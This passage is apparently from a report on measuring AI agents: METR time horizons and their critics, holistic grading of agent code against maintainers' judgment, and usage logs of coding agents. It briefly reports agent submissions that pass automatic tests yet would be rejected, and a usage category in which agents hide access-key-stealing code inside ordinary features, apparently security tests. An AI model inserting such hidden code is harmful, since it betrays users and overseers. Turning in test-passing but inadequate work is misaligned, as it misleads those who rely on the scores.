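| 44 minutes | 72% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 16 hours | 17% | Under 1% |

The choice matters most for long tasks. An evaluator asking whether a model could ever complete two days of harmful work would be worried by one column and reassured by the other.

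METR's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, while the constant-rate curve gives 44. This difference is not a reason to reject the constant-rate curve, because the 25 minutes comes from the logistic curve. METR's curve also averages over tasks of very different difficulty. Even if each task had its own constant failure rate, the average success rate would fall more slowly than a single constant rate predicts, because the easy tasks would keep it up at long lengths.

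The data don't settle the question. METR tried a Weibull curve, which includes the constant rate as a special case but also lets the rate rise or fall as the task goes on. It predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the constant-rate and logistic forms on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down. It is sensible to read METR's curve the same way.

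### The trend from 2019 to November 2026

METR plots each record-setting model's time horizon on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date, and fits a straight line to the points. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. They also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

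The January 2026 revision shows how much the doubling time depends on the starting date and the tasks.

| Starting point of the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. With the new tasks, early versions of GPT-4 scored lower than before and recent models scored higher, which made the trend line steeper.

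In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. At about 110 days, this falls between the January figures for trends starting in 2023 and in 2024. It confirms that the doubling time is shorter than the original estimate of seven months, but it isn't evidence that growth sped up further during 2026.

METR's estimates for individual models, with 95% intervals, also depend on the suite.

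| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 hours (0.5 to 1.6) | 1.0 hours (0.5 to 1.8) |
| o3 | 1.6 hours (0.8 to 2.8) | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

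METR corrected an error in its fitting in March 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is from after the correction and the others are from before it, so the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is probably somewhat larger than the figures show. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours without any change to the model, so anyone quoting a horizon has to name the task suite used to measure it.

### From 40 hours to 200

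Suppose a developer has a model with a 40-hour horizon and wants to know when to expect one at 200 hours, or five working weeks. Going from 40 to 200 hours takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 8.4 months. The fast and slow ends of METR's interval give 4.9 and 11.4 months.

The spread looks worse at a fixed date. After eight months, the central estimate is about 190 hours, but the interval runs from about 120 to 560 hours. A safety team that plans its next round of tests from the central estimate could find that the model's time horizon is already far longer than the longest task the team has prepared.

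These calculations treat the 40-hour estimate as exact. If it were proportionally as uncertain as the estimate for Opus 4.6, the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 220 hours, and the model might already have passed 200. The interval for the doubling time also assumes that the trend will continue, which no fit to past models can establish.

Such a forecast can fail quickly, as one of Cotra's did. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration, and predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. By early March, Cotra had raised the December forecast to more than 100 hours.

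Cotra also doubts that the time horizon concept works for multi-week tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually benefits from a design document and from being split into pieces. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. Still, an increase in time horizon from 40 to 200 hours could mean much less than the increase from 8 to 40 did.

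### Saturation

A test saturates when the best models fail too few of its tasks. The January suite was nearly saturated when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

An evaluator needs results on both sides of the point where a curve crosses 50% to locate that point. Opus 4.6 had plenty of results on shorter tasks but only a handful on longer ones. Some rounds of the bootstrap leave out most of the tasks the model failed. In those rounds, the curve barely falls within the suite's range of task lengths, and the fitted crossing is well beyond the longest task. This is why an estimate of 12 hours can have an upper limit of 66 hours.

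Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But the models soon caught up, and METR posted its 16-hour warning on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An estimate above 16 hours shows that a model is very capable, but it can't establish that a 30-hour model is better than a 20-hour one.

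Saturation also makes small technical choices matter more. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program fitted each curve with a penalty on the square of its slope. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to prevent extreme slopes, but here it made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve can match those passes only by crossing 50% at a longer task length. The error therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

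The curve is also sensitive to results on easy tasks. Models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, where a steep logistic curve would predict almost certain success. The fitting procedure penalizes each such failure heavily, which leads to a shallower curve. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

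METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the same results. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most methods lowered recent models' 50% horizons and many raised their 80% horizons, but the estimates generally stayed within the published intervals. To compare the methods, METR removed one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that METR's use of a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

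### Is human time the right scale?

METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for AI. In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with two alternatives. The first replaces log₂ t with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, so the data determine how quickly difficulty rises with human time. The second uses item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school examinations that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pupils' results, and applies it to models and tasks instead. Each task gets its own difficulty, which human time and task family only partly predict.

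Both alternatives predicted held-out families of tasks better than the same-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, because difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the three methods gave nearly the same horizons.

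The second alternative also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs of the same task. If the runs were independent, a model would pass them all or fail them all on about 60% of tasks. The observed figure is 83%, so the method gives repeated runs less weight.

Nguyen and Fithian then plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability better than task length, at least between 2 and 30 minutes. This doesn't affect the exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again there, a modest improvement in ability could raise horizons from 40 to 200 hours.

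METR had already called human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty and named it as one of its two largest sources of uncertainty, along with which tasks are in the suite. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single spline to all the models, which gives the curve far more data and probably explains the better result.

### Errors in the human times

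Even if human time is the right scale, METR measured it roughly. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how much this affects the results. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. If the times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

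The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in task length, because the trend is fitted on a logarithmic scale. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem because they affect only the strong models. One possible error of this kind is bias from stronger baseliners taking harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler says could change the doubling time.

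Some long tasks appear to be listed with the wrong length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR also expects that it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, because the largest values in noisy data tend to be large partly because of error.

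METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero error. By this method, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25 to 40% lower, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task above eight hours as eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

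Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, a correction similar in size to the previous one but opposite in direction. A reader who hears about only one of them will get the wrong idea about whether METR's numbers are too high or too low.

### The case against the chart

Critics have complained that the chart depends on very few tasks. In *how to game the metr plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks that were between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter on the post replied that the conclusion also relies on six years of earlier models and on exponential trends in other data sets.

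Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph* (2026), rejects that reply. In a comment at Transformer, a publication about AI, Witkin argues that the other data sets share METR's faults, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. This is a good argument against treating the other trends as independent confirmation. It is weaker against the claim that models have improved enormously at this kind of task, since training for a type of work is one way to get better at it. METR's checks address only part of the problem. Keeping most tasks private guards against memorised answers but can't prevent companies from training on similar work.

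Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss argues that the hard ones pull the horizon down more than the easy ones push it up. In METR's analysis, however, most corrections make the 80% horizons longer. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response method models the variation in difficulty and averages over it, and for the strongest models it still gives nearly the same success curves as the logistic. A tenfold error in the average therefore seems unlikely. Moss also says the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year, because it shifts the whole trend line down.

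A fixed 50% standard may also understate what models can do, because people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human workers. By that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual measure over the same period. The idea is attractive, but the human success curve is poor evidence, since people often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The method also depends on where the human and model curves cross, and because both are shallow, a small error in either can move that point a lot.

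*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to criticize extrapolations of the chart. The 80% horizons on real research work there are 33 and 41 times shorter. Those comparisons use horizons estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR. They are evidence against using the chart to forecast office work, which METR also warns against.

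Together, the critics have shown that a single time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but none has shown that the growth in time horizons is an artefact.

### Common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work for two hours before it stops or goes wrong. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and often write code correctly at the first attempt. A slow agent, on the other hand, might spend all night on a task that takes a person 20 minutes. The horizon also doesn't show how long people can safely leave an agent unattended, which depends on what the agent does when it fails.

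METR bases time horizons on how long tasks take a newcomer to the project, and it uses tasks with clear goals that a program can check. Most jobs involve dealing with other people. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a working day of every job, or half of all jobs. A manager who gives an eight-hour task to a model with that horizon should expect it to fail about half the time, and needs someone who can recognise when it does.

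With GPT-5's slope, doubling the horizon from 137 to 274 minutes raises success on an eight-hour task from 26% to about 39%. Doubling the horizon doesn't mean doubling the ability or halving the remaining failures.

Finally, a horizon applies only to the kind of work used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a different set of machine learning tasks and got about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, four times METR's. The doubling time it found, 4.8 months, was close to METR's for the years since 2023. METR found only a weak relation between human time and models' success on video understanding, so a horizon there would be close to meaningless even with a perfect fit. Before calculating a horizon for a new field, an evaluator should plot success against human time and check that success falls as tasks take people longer.

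## Grading work that has no automatic answer key

A program can check whether a repaired login page rejects an empty password, but not whether a colleague would be willing to maintain the repair or whether a research plan is worth a month of work. To judge these, evaluators need holistic grading, which means asking whether an expert would accept the result, not only whether it passes automatic checks. In the comparisons so far, agents have done worse under holistic grading than under automatic checks alone, sometimes much worse.

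### Why most tests stick to checkable work

Evaluators use grading programs instead of experts mainly because of cost. METR says a time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. If an expert who charges $200 to $350 an hour spent half an hour on each run, grading would cost $100,000 to $175,000 for each model. A grading program costs almost nothing to rerun and applies the same standard every time.

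Developers train heavily on whatever a program can grade, so an agent's score on such tasks may overstate what it can do alone on other work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a gap of this sort inside AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or a sense of what an adversary might do.

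### METR's 2025 comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two kinds of grading on the same work. It used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. Each had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold attempted the issues. METR then ran the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw.

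In one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The developers' tests check that "hello" cut from position 0 to 3 gives "hel", and that a family emoji made of several joined characters stays whole. They don't check whether the agent documented the function or wrote its own tests, both of which a project with hundreds of contributors depends on.

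The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, one per task, and judged that none was fit to merge into the project without changes.

| Problem | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
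| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests, so the finding that none of them was acceptable is weaker evidence than it looks. If maintainers would accept half of such work, all four would still be rejected one time in sixteen. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR spent little effort on elicitation. Project-specific instructions might have led the agent to write some of the missing documentation.

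A rejected submission can still be useful. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to repair one that had passed the tests, about a third as long as the original work took. Such a submission may save time for a developer who was going to read the code anyway, but it doesn't help someone who wants the agent to publish its work overnight.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

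In March 2026, METR (2026) followed this up with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of real software issues, scored automatically by running tests. This time the reviewers were maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written PRs.

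According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some changes broke unrelated code or failed at their main task, and LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that maintainers often cited poor code quality, such as bad style.

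Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also had them review human-written changes. Suppose they accept 80% of the human changes and 40% of the AI ones. The AI's adjusted score is then 50%, because 40% is half of the 80% that even a flawless contributor could expect. After this adjustment, the agents still scored about half of what the benchmark implied.

METR warns that the comparison with people is unequal because the models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. A single attempt is the right test for an agent that will work unsupervised, but it underestimates an agent that will respond to a reviewer's comments. The agents also used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the result is already out of date for the strongest systems.

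Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to turn the maintainer's verdict into a repeatable test called FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" In the version that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes, the agent gets a real project and one issue, and works alone in a sealed container. Hidden tests check the result, as does a rubric (a list of criteria) written by a maintainer. The rubric covers whether the change behaves correctly, leaves other features working, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

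Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's November announcement of the model. That score may understate how often maintainers would accept the model's everyday work, because the main set in version 1.1 consisted of the 100 hardest tasks and version 2.0 may be just as selective. A rubric only predicts what a maintainer would decide, so an evaluator relying on one should occasionally ask some maintainers directly.

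### METR's judgment tasks

Code is relatively easy to review because tests can check at least part of it. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that depend mostly on judgment.

One example is the task mentioned earlier in which models design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers grade the designs against a bar instead of counting points. According to Newsroom America, models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". Yet METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. These statements are compatible if "borderline above" falls short of a clear pass and a design can pass without being useful. But the apparent disagreement shows that verbal grades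 can be ambiguous, so anyone using them should state what each grade would lead the graders to do, such as run the evaluation, ask for revisions or discard it.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this kind to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026). That test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), comes from the nonprofit Redwood Research and contains over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and the model both score each argument, and the evaluator compares the two sets of scores. The expert scores serve as a kind of answer key, but a newly designed evaluation has none, so somebody has to read it.

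Press accounts of the update describe only these two judgment tasks. With so few, a model's grade could rise because its training happened to cover evaluation design rather than because its judgment improved more widely. A June test by METR (2026) gives this concern some support. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

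### Scoring how an agent does research

A final grade doesn't show where such a project went wrong. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by recording the agents' work from start to finish. They ran seven models three times each on 36 research and engineering tasks, for a total of 756 runs costing about $100,000. Each task gives the agent a working but poor solution, such as slow code for a graphics chip, and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A program scores the result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting version and an expert's solution.

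They also scored three parts of the process, using fixed rules and no AI judge.

- *Solution framing* depends on the best result so far at early, middle and late points of the run, so an agent that finds a good direction quickly scores higher.
- *Execution* depends on whether each new version runs and gives correct results, with deductions for failed builds.
- *Feedback control* compares the final version with the best one the agent had along the way, and measures how well it recovered when a change made things worse.

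GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with nearly equal results (0.663 and 0.652) and identical framing scores. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 to 0.889) and Gemini on feedback control (0.920 to 0.858), so a developer would need to fix different things in each. One limit of these process scores is that the framing score favors early gains, so a routine trick that works at once counts for more than a deep idea that takes six hours to improve the result.

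Repeated runs varied a lot. The best and worst models' scores differed by 0.237 when averaged over three runs, but by only 0.122 when comparing each model's best run. Weaker models can often find a strong solution, but less consistently. On these tasks, a user could run the agent three times and let the scoring program pick the best result. Without an automatic key, an expert has to pick it, so the average better indicates what an unsupervised agent will deliver.

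The team took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in total, and used AI judges to look for real novelty. Three solutions qualified. The rest mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and the paper concludes that current agents are closer to engineering optimisers than to autonomous researchers. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the tasks rewarded improvement and gave no credit for originality, and a sensible engineer with an eight-hour limit would also try known techniques first. The count of three would be easier to interpret alongside the number of new methods human experts produced in the same time.

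### Choosing a grader

To grade open-ended work, an evaluator can convene a panel of experts, write a rubric for someone else to apply, or write one for an AI model to apply. To compare the costs, suppose five models each produce one answer to each of 20 tasks, and experts charge the same $200 to $350 an hour. The hours below are assumptions, and timing a few cases first would give better estimates for a real evaluation.

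| Method | Expert time for the first 100 answers | Cost | Cost of the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Two experts, one hour each per answer | $40,000 to $70,000 | The same |
| Rubric applied by a person | Four hours to write each rubric, 15 minutes per answer | $21,000 to $36,750 | $5,000 to $8,750 |
| Rubric applied by an AI model | The same rubrics, plus a two-expert panel on 30 answers as a check | $28,000 to $49,000, plus model fees | Model fees and a smaller check |

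Evaluators need to pay people to check an AI grader's scores, so it is not the cheapest option for a single round. It becomes cheap only when they use the same tasks to test many models. A panel of experts is the best choice for a few important decisions, because experts can notice flaws that the writers of a rubric did not anticipate. A rubric makes it clearer why an answer failed, but an agent can meet every criterion and still produce something that nobody wants.

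Any of these graders can also give partial credit, which changes the result considerably. In METR's 2025 comparison, every reviewed submission had at least three of the five problems, 60% had at least four and 20% had all five. Awarding a fifth of a mark for each problem avoided would have raised the average score from zero to about 24%. With equal weights, a missing paragraph of documentation would also lose as many marks as a function that doesn't work. As with the desktop tests, a decision about unsupervised use should rest on the share of results that experts would accept outright.

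### Checking that graders agree

Two experts should grade at least a sample of the answers independently, without knowing which model (or person) produced them. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, a two-grader relative of the Fleiss' kappa used earlier for ratings of agent code:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes.

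Suppose two maintainers review 100 changes. Both accept the same 30 and reject the same 50, and they disagree on the other 20, with each accepting 10 that the other rejects. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each accepts 40% overall, so chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. This is moderate agreement, which is enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one but not to rank two agents of similar ability.

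Now suppose the agent is much worse. Both maintainers accept 1 change, both reject 89, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. Raw agreement rises to 90%, but kappa falls to about 0.11, because two people who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Reporting only the 90% would hide how rarely they accept the same change. Kappa is also unstable with so few acceptances, so the evaluator should publish the four counts. For a scale with several grades, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between opposite ends of the scale.

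The same calculation gives a standard for an AI grader. If experts agree with each other at 0.58, a model that agrees with them at 0.55 does about as well as another expert. If it agrees with them at only 0.2, its grades are measuring something other than what the experts are judging. The evaluator should repeat the check for each model under test, since a grader can be accurate on average and still favour answers from its own family of models. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) write in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise. This is a reason to release the rubrics and individual grades from holistic grading wherever the tasks allow it.

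### Missing judgment, or a lag?

These results may mean that agents have become excellent at reaching goals that others set but still can't choose good goals themselves. Mythos 5's poor choices and the shortage of new methods both support this interpretation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. METR's maintainer study also found signs that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, though this was one of its weaker findings.

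Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at hard-to-verify tasks with AI not improving at them. Models have improved steadily on LMCA for three years, and if the trend since 2023 held, they would match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd estimates that progress on hard-to-verify work lags by a couple of years.

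The improvement is real, but all of these trends come from work that someone could score. A model can learn to predict how experts would rate an argument without being able to write a good one. Data from real work point to slower progress. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's models could handle inside the company grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

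For software, a lag seems the better explanation. In 2025, METR's reviewers objected mostly to missing tests, documentation and formatting, which an agent can learn to supply. METR noted at the time that good AI graders might let developers train for such qualities directly. Two tasks and one year of grades are too little evidence to show whether a lag also explains the results on deciding which research is worth doing, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. An evaluator who wants to measure a trend should keep the old models' answers and mix them, unlabelled, with each new batch. Otherwise, a rise in grades may only reflect a change in the graders' standards.

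## Measuring autonomy in real use

Usage records cover the tasks people actually gave an agent, rather than tasks chosen by an evaluator. The company that runs the agent can log when it started and stopped, what actions it took, and when a person approved, refused or interrupted. For the login-page agent, such a log would show what a test score can't: whether the two founders let it publish overnight, how often they stepped in, and whether it accessed the customer database. But because nobody controls the tasks, a change in the numbers can come from the model, its users or the work they choose to hand over.

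### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sources. Claude Code provided whole sessions, but from only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work. The public API, through which other companies connect their programs to Claude, covered thousands of customers. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, but could not reliably link them into sessions. Privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them and Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could.

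To measure how long the agent works alone, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over the months studied. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who makes 100 requests a week would see a turn that long about once every ten weeks.

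The longest turns then shortened slightly, to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

A long turn isn't necessarily productive. Turns get longer when users set harder tasks and shorter when the model speeds up or splits the work among sub-agents. Anthropic's Fast Mode makes Claude Opus 4.6 write 2.5 times as fast, which would shorten a turn without changing what the agent did. Turns also get longer when the agent is stuck. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

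The choice of statistic can greatly change how autonomous an agent appears. OpenAI found in records of its coding agent, Codex, that by May 2026, 70.2% of users had made a request that would take a person more than an hour. The median turn could still be 45 seconds, because a user needs only one such request to count towards the 70.2%, and an agent may do an hour of human work in a few minutes.

### Approving less and interrupting more

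Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, which is not the default. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Newcomers check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. This fits the data, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. And people who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have stopped using the product before their 750th session. Following the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, would help separate these explanations.

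The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, which reflect the agent's permissions more than its judgment. Counting questions also doesn't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. An evaluator could check this by having experts read a sample of sessions and mark where a careful colleague would have asked.

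On the public API, a human was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was processing text from a customer.

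### What the actions put at risk

Claude scored each API action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm if the action went wrong. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside an ordinary-looking feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
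| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Publishing repairs to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most actions scored low on risk. About 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Many of the riskiest groups of actions, including those involving stolen keys, were probably security tests. Anthropic also can't tell whether the agents placed real trades or simulated ones.

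The averages hide the cases that matter most for safety. Even 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Counting by action also gives more weight to long coding jobs, which make up nearly half of the traffic. If one agent makes 300 harmless file edits and another sends a single wrong payment, only one of the 301 actions counted is harmful. Anthropic left out groups with too few customers, so a rare but dangerous use wouldn't appear. An organisation studying its own agents should list every irreversible action separately and record who, if anyone, approved it.

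### Do people hold agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its three pieces of evidence vary widely in strength.

The weakest evidence for a gap is a comparison with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest Claude Code turns last about 42 minutes, but that is the agent's running time, while the five hours are human working time. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, so at that speed the longest turns would show no gap. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

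Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest category of task doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that people stepped in less without getting worse results. However, improvements in the model, once users noticed them, would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that the model could already have worked with less intervention. Claude also judged how difficult the tasks were and whether it had succeeded, and interventions per session would fall if sessions got shorter.

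The third piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Turns later got shorter, even though the models hadn't become worse. Something other than capability clearly affects turn length. But if a user had let an agent run for another hour, the extra work might have been wasted.

Whether a model can handle more freedom also depends on how much failure the user can accept. A 50% success rate may be fine for a draft that someone will check but useless for unattended changes to a hospital's appointments. Human help seems to have still mattered on long tasks in 2026. In OpenAI's records of its own research staff, someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

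Anthropic's inference is therefore plausible for short coding tasks whose results are easy to check and undo, but it remains unproven for long or consequential ones. The developer could test it directly by randomly letting some sessions run without approval, in an environment where every action can be reversed, and comparing their accepted results and damage with those of ordinary sessions.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

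OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research staff were running 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, added up across all the agents working in parallel, including those started by other agents. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds in the same time.

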